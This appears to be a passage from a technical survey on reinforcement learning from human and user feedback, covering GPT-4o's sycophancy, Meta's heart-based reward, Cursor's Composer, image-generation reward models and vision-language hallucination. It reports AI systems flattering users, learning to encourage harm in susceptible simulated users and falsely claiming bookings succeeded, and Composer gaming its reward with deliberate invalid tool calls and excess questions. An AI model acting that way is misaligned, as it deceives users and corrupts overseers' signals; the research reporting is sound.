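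OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second gave more detail about training. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

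The thumbs data was therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiments that removed the changes one at a time, so its accounts do not show how much of the shift came from users' feedback.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received it with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

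Afterwards, OpenAI said it would measure sycophancy before each release and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release even when the A/B test was favourable. OpenAI also planned a trial phase for volunteers. Most of these changes affect which models it releases rather than what it rewards. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in its rewards, but it did not say it would stop using the thumbs data.

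### How approval gives flattery a positive advantage

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. The policy points out the flaw half the time and praises the plan the other half. The primary reward signal scores the honest answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. Users approve of the honest answer 40% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the approval rate, the flattering answer gets a higher reward than the honest one when w is greater than 0.5.

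| Weight on approval, w | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery | Advantage of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.1 |

The primary signal rewards honesty more than flattery in every row, but once w exceeds 0.5, training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, so the numbers only illustrate how a new signal can outweigh an old one.

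Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version of this condition. Let p be the share of the original policy's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and let Δ be the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. If β is the weight of the KL penalty and training moves the policy only a little, agreement changes by about

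p(1 − p) · Δ / β

With p at 0.5, Δ at 0.2 and β at 1, agreement rises by about 5 percentage points. If the original policy agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises by about 0.2 points, so a model that is confident of the facts changes little. The average advantage of an agreeing answer is (1 − p)Δ, which has the same sign as Δ. When training moves the policy further, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can then increase agreement even if Δ is negative.

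To measure how often Δ is positive, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Training with these reward models would therefore have taught a policy to confirm users' mistakes on a large minority of prompts, even though the models scored corrections higher on most. The share could be different for answers a policy writes without being told which side to take.

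The theory also gives the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from growing. For small changes to the policy, this penalty is about Δ, so subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every agreeing answer would be enough in the example above. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so developers need a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty.

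### Whether people prefer agreement

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to favour answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three public datasets. A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

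| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Paid raters talking to the assistant | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from valid claims. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14% in the first two datasets and 4% in the third. But Chatbot Arena visitors often preferred answers that endorsed moral claims the grader considered invalid. They are the group most like the ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up, because they are ordinary users, not hired raters.

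Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but Anthropic's raters also judged answers to their own requests, and their preference for answers that endorsed invalid moral claims was much smaller than that of Chatbot Arena's users. The datasets differ in too many ways to settle whether the conjecture is right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices without training models on them.

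Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position. They used GRPO to train one small Llama model on each scheme and another on a scheme favouring the opposite value. On average, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites.

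Human feedback may also strengthen sycophancy that a model already has. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether sycophancy exists before training on human feedback. One group found it in models trained only to predict text, but a later test on OpenAI's models of that kind did not reproduce the result.

A model's memory of a user can make it agree more, without any further training. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user just before the request raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

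### Learning which users to flatter

A model that can tell users apart can learn to flatter only those who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and does not need two answers to the same prompt. After each round of training, the simulated users rated conversations with the newest model.

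The original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage violence or drug use in therapy-like conversations, because the simulated users gave a thumbs-up when it supported what they wanted to do. In another task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

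Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

This can happen because an advantage compares actions in the same state, and the state includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that encouraging a harmful habit earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. The average reward is 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, so a policy that treated everyone alike would learn to avoid encouragement. With a susceptible user, however, encouragement has a positive advantage, which the reactions of the other 98% do not reduce. In the experiment, background details implied that some users were gullible and others independent, but the result also held when the details did not imply this.

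The targeting was hard to detect because, with 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to each round, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour very little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by questioning the weather at their destination.

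Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note that raters lose this protection when they talk to the model themselves, as they did at Anthropic. The experiment used simulated users, so it does not show how many real people would reward harmful answers. However, its result with only 2% of users vulnerable suggests that even a small number could be enough for a model to learn to target them.

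### Meta's reward for hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports a more controlled test. Meta trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to a reward for users' approval.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot could show approval by pressing and holding an answer to leave a heart. About 0.1% of answers received one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to come back. If the share of answers with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of returning in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation and may not be causal, since people who already enjoy the chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

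Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They trained it on a million answers, 100,000 of which had received one. The rest counted as negative examples, although most users who leave no heart probably don't mean it as a complaint. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

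The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, were trained on feedback from paid annotators. Their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to test prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
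|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

For the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37% for this increase and less than 1% to about 19% for the smaller one. They treated every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

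Han and colleagues give the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The difference between scores is more informative. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

The extra hearts came with a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye on every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

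In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. They were probably reacting to the conversation rather than the farewell, so the heart reflected the value of the state more than the advantage of the action. The reward model apparently credited the farewell, which meant a policy could raise its score by ending conversations.

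The other rewards did little to prevent this because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. On the prompts used for hearts, an answer with a needless goodbye could earn a high reward without being helpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI assistant called Composer, which edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer on programmers' reactions while they use it. Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its tool for completing code as people type. A cycle takes about five hours:

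1. Programmers work with the current version and produce billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards and updates all of the model's parameters.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers.
4. If the tests show no serious decline, the new version replaces the old one.

Because the cycle is short, people react to nearly the same model that the update changes, which avoids much of the trouble Deep COACH had with outdated ratings. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch. Older data would also increase the risk of over-optimisation.

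Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, as described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). There, the baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same task, and Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. In live use, a programmer normally sees only one attempt at a request, so Cursor has to calculate the baseline differently, but Jackson and colleagues do not explain how.

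Live training is attractive because it needs no simulated user. Software can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but programmers are much harder to simulate because they may give vague instructions or change their minds.

Cursor has not published its full reward formula. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the reward depends, for example, on whether the programmer keeps an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor reports the same two measures from an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them.

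| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the first two measures were also part of the reward, their improvement is weaker evidence that the code got better, because the model was trained to improve them. Faster responses may also have put programmers in a better mood, which could explain some of the fall in complaints.

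### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned at least two ways to get higher rewards without writing better code. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would then be discarded instead of penalized.

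Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Its average reward for trying is −0.6, so without a separate baseline for such tasks, training makes it less likely to try. Examples with broken calls are discarded and have no effect on training, so nothing makes those calls less likely. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, broken calls gain some of the probability that genuine attempts lose.

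Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, an honest attempt is better because its reward is −0.6. If Composer does each half the time, the average reward is −0.8, so honest attempts have an advantage of +0.2 and broken calls have an advantage of −0.2.

The second problem was that Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. If a question earns 0, asking is better than attempting any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, even when the request is clear. Programmers want a question when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not penalise all questions. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring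 the model and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, but has not said what it changed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in live training but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward must mean a better model. That condition is hard to meet. Composer's two tricks worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and GPT-4o's users liked the sycophantic version in the A/B test. Programmers have an advantage over people who ask for personal advice because they can run the code and see whether it works. But Composer typically receives feedback within an hour, and a hidden bug or security flaw may take months to appear.

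Cursor expects later versions to work for hours before anybody checks the result. Feedback will then be clearer, because the user will judge a complete piece of work, but it will arrive less often and will not show which of several hundred actions caused a problem. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added written hints to training to correct individual mistakes. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, a hint at that point lists the available tools. Cursor then trains the model on that turn only, using a form of self-distillation, as in the experiments with users' replies.

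### Who reacts and who stays silent

At Meta, users gave a heart to only about one answer in a thousand, and the hearts clustered in conversations about friendship with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A reward based on hearts therefore gives people who use a chatbot in those ways extra influence over a model that also answers everyone else.

Because most users leave no reaction, an advantage can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that a plain answer satisfies 80% of users and a warm but less useful one satisfies 60%. Of the satisfied users, one in 1,000 leaves a heart on the plain answer and two in 1,000 leave one on the warm answer. For every 100,000 users, the plain answer then receives 80 hearts and the warm one 120. If the policy produces both equally often, the average is 100, and the warm answer gets a positive advantage even though it satisfies fewer people. Collecting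 more hearts would reduce the noise in this estimate but not correct its sign.

Cursor's main measure avoids some of this bias. Every edit is eventually kept or removed, so the signal does not depend on who chooses to press a button. Complaints are a less complete signal, because a programmer who gives up and closes the editor sends no dissatisfied message. A reward based only on messages would score that session as a success.

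A reward model can only predict people's reactions from old ones, so a live comparison has the advantage of showing how they respond to the new model's own answers. Before the experiment on hearts, Meta's reward model had predicted the live results of ten earlier versions with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those versions had been trained directly on its scores. When Meta trained on them, the average predicted score rose by 18% with the lower weight and 33% with the higher one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model still correctly predicted which version would receive more hearts, but it overestimated both gains.

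Random assignment makes a live comparison fair by giving each version a similar mix of users. It does not control which users react, so in the example above, a test that counted hearts would also favor the warm answer. Measuring something that training did not reward is more informative. Experts could check a random sample of answers from both versions for errors and unjustified agreement, which would also show how often the reward was positive for a bad answer or negative for a good one. None of the three companies has published such a check.

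Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If training teaches a model to exploit the 2% of users who reward it for bad advice, their extra approval makes the overall result look better. A random sample of 100 users would contain about two of them on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none.

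## Human judgements of images and image descriptions

People who ask a model for a picture can usually see at a glance whether they got what they wanted. A written description takes longer to judge because the rater has to compare each detail with the image. A fluent description may also mention things that the image does not show, which are known as hallucinations. Researchers have used human judgements to train models to generate and describe images, with datasets ranging from a few hundred clicks to more than 100,000 comparisons.

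### Denoising as a chain of actions

Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often 50. It works on a latent, a compressed form of the image that another network turns into pixels at the end. At each step, the model predicts the clean latent from the noisy one and the prompt. It then draws a slightly cleaner latent at random from a bell curve whose centre depends on the prediction. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt and the current latent, and the action is the next latent.

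Generators of this kind, known as diffusion models, give no probability for the finished image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, therefore concluded that developers could not train them in the same way as language models. But the probability of each single step is easy to calculate, and a policy gradient needs nothing more. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, use a method built on this idea, denoising diffusion policy optimisation:

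θ ← θ + α · R(z₀) · Σₜ ∇ log π(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c)

Here c is the prompt, zₜ is the latent with t steps left, and R is the reward for the finished latent z₀. The full version adds PPO's clipping. Every step receives the same reward, as GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the model draws two roses instead of one, the low reward applies to the steps that formed the vase as well as those that formed the extra rose.

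### From "good" and "best" to a reward

In each round, HERO generates a batch of images for one prompt. A person marks the good ones and picks the best of them, and the rest count as bad. A small network then learns to turn each latent into a list of numbers, placing the good images closer to the best one than the bad images are. With S as the cosine similarity between two lists, which runs from −1 to 1, training reduces

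max( S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5, 0 )

The penalty disappears once the good images are at least 0.5 more similar to the best image than the bad ones are. The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would push the good images away from the best. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image.

Hiranaka and colleagues write the update without a baseline, so an image with a small positive reward still becomes more likely. Subtracting the batch average from each reward would turn the rewards into advantages.

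| Image | Reward from the label alone | Advantage | Reward from similarity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | +0.4 | 1.0 | +0.38 |
| Good, similar to the best | 1 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.28 |
| Good, but in another style | 1 | +0.4 | 0.5 | −0.12 |
| Bad | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| Bad | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.32 |

The similarity reward is more detailed than the labels, but the extra detail comes from the network rather than the person. In this example, the third image's reward has the wrong sign because the image looks unlike the favourite. The extra detail still seems to have helped in practice. On a prompt for a narcissus flower reflected in a spring, 91% of images succeeded with the similarity reward and 78% with the labels alone. Measuring similarity to the average good image instead of the best one gave 82%.

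HERO also uses the person's choices, without advantages, to set the starting noise for new images. It saves the noise that produced the good images and starts the next batch from noise close to it, with about half of the new images starting near the noise of the best one. The trained model keeps using these starting points after training. Its success rates therefore reflect both a better policy and better starting noise, and the main results do not separate the two.

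### How many judgements each task took

Four of the tasks each used a person's judgements of 512 images, 64 in each of eight rounds. Correcting deformed hands took 1,152 judgements over nine rounds. Hiranaka and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on the scores of PickScore, a public reward model built from 584,000 comparisons. The table gives the share of images that met the request.

| Request | Judgements for HERO | Original model | Trained on PickScore | HERO |
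|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 512 | 35.4% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 512 | 42.2% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| A narcissus and its reflection | 512 | 40.6% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 512 | 41.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |
| A normal hand | 1,152 | 11.9% | not tested | 34.2% |

Using PickScore as the reward made the train-window images worse. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer a landscape with no window in the way, so a reward model trained on general preferences penalises the window that the prompt specifies. The window would then lower an image's estimated advantage instead of raising it. But this task did not really need human feedback, because the original model succeeded 93.8% of the time when GPT-4 rewrote the prompt in more detail. For the cat and the narcissus, though, rewriting the prompts lowered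 the success rate.

An earlier method, D3PO, reached 33.3% on hands with about 5,000 judgements. The claim that HERO needs less than a quarter as many is based on a comparison with this result. The two methods' results come from different papers, whose judges may have had different ideas of a normal hand.

In the other four tasks, three people each trained their own version and then judged whether its images succeeded. This is a fair test of whether HERO can learn what one person wants, but weaker evidence that other people would approve of the images. Two evaluators who trained models on the mountain prompt ended up with one green landscape and one snowy one, and each preference carried over to a new prompt about a hiker. Training a model to avoid nudity on a single prompt also raised the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. Most new requests, though, would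 require a person to judge images again.

### A reward model for any prompt

Xu and colleagues instead built a single reward model for all prompts, called ImageReward. Over two months, annotators from a data company rated images on how well they matched the prompt, how realistic they were and whether they were harmful, then ranked four to nine images for each prompt. The rankings produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts that real users had written.

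Pairs of annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons, and ImageReward matched the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's contractors, 65% agreement means that each annotator is right about 77% of the time. A perfect reward model would match them on about 77% of pairs, so ImageReward still had room to improve. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

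Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion without a policy gradient. The reward model is a neural network, so an algorithm can calculate how a small change to an image would change its score and pass that information back to the generator. Their method does this at a step chosen at random from the last ten of 40, because predictions of the finished image all scored low during the first 15 steps, and good and bad images became easy to tell apart only after about 30. The method doesn't calculate advantages, since it never compares an image's score with the policy's average. It relies on the reward model to identify which small changes are improvements. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's images to the original's in 58.8% of comparisons.

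The same experiments suggest that a policy can easily exploit a fixed reward model for images. In RAFT, an alternative method, the generator makes many images, the reward model selects the best, the generator trains on them, and the process repeats. The table shows how often people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's on real users' prompts.

| Training with ImageReward | Win rate against the original model |
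|---|---|
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% |
| Gradients from the reward model | 58.8% |

Xu and colleagues say that RAFT overfits as the rounds continue. This looks like reward hacking, since each round selects images that the reward model scores highly, yet people like the results less in later rounds. Repeatedly training a generator on its own images could also make them worse, whatever the reward, and human win rates alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

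### Giving the reward model facts about the picture

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. They describe it as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers made 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers for a total of $3,000. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if there was no difference, the more helpful one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores.

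In early tests, the reward model often missed hallucinations because it had started from the same weak vision-language model as the policy. The policy learned to raise its score with longer answers. Anthropic had dealt with outdated reward models by collecting new comparisons, but Sun and colleagues considered this too costly and doubted that it would improve a reward model's visual ability. Instead, they gave the reward model facts alongside the image and the answer. These were five human-written captions of the image or, for some multiple-choice questions, explanations of the correct answer. The policy did not receive them.

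If all five captions describe a dog alone in a room, the reward model can reject an answer that mentions two people without having to check the picture for them. But captions cover only the main contents and may omit a remote control on the sofa, so they cannot show whether an answer that mentions one is correct.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy, ordinary RLHF raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answers about images, from 86.3 to 93.4. The score on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination that Sun and colleagues designed, stayed at 1.8. The version with facts scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. It also penalised long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution, so the captions may not explain all of the improvement.

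The share of answers containing a hallucination barely moved, even though the MMHal-Bench score improved.

| Policy | Score before RLHF | Score after | Answers with hallucinations before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.76 | 2.05 | 67% | 68% |
| 13 billion parameters | 2.43 | 2.53 | 55% | 57% |

The test has only 96 questions, so these increases amount to one or two answers. RLHF probably made the answers more useful without making hallucinations rarer. The bigger drop in hallucinations came earlier, when the researchers added human-written answers and captions to the ordinary training data. At that stage, the larger model's rate fell from 84% to 55%.

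### Correcting the wrong words

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that comparing whole descriptions loses much of what the rater knows. One description may misstate the time on a clock and another the number of people, so raters disagree about which is better, and neither choice shows the correct time. The descriptions also differ in length and wording, and a model can learn from those differences instead of the ones that decided the choice.

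Their annotators rewrote only the false parts of a description. They corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts, and the answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the errors involved objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Like step labels for maths solutions, the corrections locate errors, but they also supply the right words.

Suppose a model writes, "A black dog watches television while two people sit behind it," and the room contains no people. If a rater prefers another description, training makes the whole sentence less likely, including the dog and the television. If an annotator instead deletes the people, the original and corrected answers differ only there. DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the corrected answer relative to the original. Words before the first correction are the same in both answers and have the same context, so their contributions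 to this relative probability cancel exactly. Words after the correction follow slightly different text, so their contributions cancel only approximately. The difference therefore comes mostly from the words the annotator changed, even with ordinary DPO.

Yu and colleagues strengthen this effect with a version they call dense DPO. It calculates the score of an answer as

(1/N) · [ Σ log π(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log π(corrected tokens) ]

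where γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 8 of 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to about 42%.

People checked the models' answers on 146 test questions. The starting model was Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model.

| Model | Any hallucination | Invented or wrong objects | Wrong positions | Wrong numbers |
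|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Trained only on a public set of questions about images | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% applies to object hallucinations. For hallucinations of any kind, the reduction is about 26%, and half of that came from ordinary training on the public questions. The corrections appear to account for all of the improvement on objects and positions, but only a small part of the improvement on numbers. Dense DPO beat ordinary DPO by two percentage points overall, or about three answers, so the form of the feedback mattered much more than the extra weight used in Dense DPO.

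To compare corrections with whole-answer verdicts, Yu and colleagues also trained the same model on 2,200 of the comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. With 200 corrections, it hallucinated about as rarely as with all 2,200 comparisons. This supports the argument about credit, but the annotators had corrected Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons covered answers by a version of LLaVA. The experiments with reward models and ArmoRM showed that feedback on a policy's own answers is often more useful, which may explain some of the advantage of corrections.

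Training a model on better descriptions can make it hallucinate more. The researchers trained their model to imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger OpenAI model. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose to 75.3%. They suggest that the model had learned to report details it could not detect. Corrections avoid much of this risk because they keep the model's own level of detail, but they may have slightly reduced its performance on some tasks. On LLaVA-Bench, its score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning.

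### Judging the text without the picture

When raters compare whole answers, their labels are only as reliable as their inspection of the image. Suppose one description is plain but accurate, and the other is livelier but contains one invented detail. If most raters miss the invented detail and choose the livelier description, the labels favour the wrong answer, as they do when raters believe a persuasive but wrong argument.

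Careful checking takes time that raters may not have. At $15 an hour, the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues spent per comparison would pay for 72 seconds of work. Even their training material for raters contained a mistake. In one example, about a sleeping cat, the first answer is labelled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation underneath, it gets the cat's paws wrong and the second answer is factual.

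Automatic graders may judge answers about an image without being given the image. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 judges answers using a list of objects in the image and a reference answer, because the version available at the time accepted only text. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether two models' answers contained hallucinations. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable for detecting hallucinations because the lists left too much out, so they used human judges instead. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well on the test.

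A reward model can also learn to ignore the image, because the wording alone is often enough to predict which answers people preferred. Photographs of streets usually contain people, so a description that mentions people is usually right. A reward model that judges only the text would give that description a positive advantage for every street, including the empty ones. One way to detect this is to score the same description with the correct picture and then with a different one. If the score hardly changes, the reward model is ignoring the image.

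Vision-language models also guess from context in this way. Yu and colleagues compared how often models invented common objects overall and in scenes where those objects are typical, such as kitchens and streets. The rate in typical scenes was higher by 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA 1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V, but only 1.7 for the model trained on corrections. That model may have learned to rely more on the picture because its training pairs differed only in the false words, which left it little else to learn from.

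These experiments measured the finished images and answers, and in some cases how often a reward model agreed with people. None measured how often an image, a denoising step or a phrase received a signal with the wrong sign. RLHF-V is best suited to such a count because its annotators marked which words were false. A researcher could run a reward model that scores whole answers on the same descriptions and check how much of its penalty fell on sentences the annotators had not marked.

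### Larger datasets with reasons and separate scores

The projects from 2023 relied on models that are now several generations old. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 comparisons on about 30,000 questions, including about 4,200 on videos. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, and experts checked their work. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

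Annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers and explained their rankings. Separate scores can show that an answer is pleasant but false, which a single overall judgement would hide. To break ties, the annotators wrote a correct answer if all the answers were bad, and created a bad one by adding deliberate errors if all were good. However, these deliberate errors may differ from those a model makes.

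The reward model writes a critique of an answer, then uses it to score the answer. The annotators' comments were accurate but too short to help much as training examples, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand them, instructing it not to add new claims. They then trained policies with DPO, giving more weight to pairs that the reward model scored far apart. This emphasises clear differences in quality, but also any pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly by a wide margin.

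This method improved LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, by an average of 19.5% on conversation benchmarks and 60% on safety benchmarks. These averages do not show how much of the gain came from fewer invented details. People ranked answers from other models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this is offline feedback.

Zhang and colleagues chose human annotators because GPT-4o did much worse than experts at comparing answers about images. They hope their reward model can take over part of the work. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) also describes preference data for images as much more complex and expensive to collect than data for text, and notes that very few good reward models for images and text are public. It proposes a hybrid reward that depends less on any single learned model. Sun and colleagues had done something similar on a small scale in 2023 by combining their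 reward model's score with a check against known answers. Such a check can correct the sign of an advantage without a rater, but only for questions with recorded answers.

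## Human corrections in training the π*0.6 robot model

A person can correct a robot by taking over the controls when it is about to fail and moving its arms the right way. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for training a robot on these corrections together with its own practice. The method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The company used it to teach a robot model, also called π*0.6, to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

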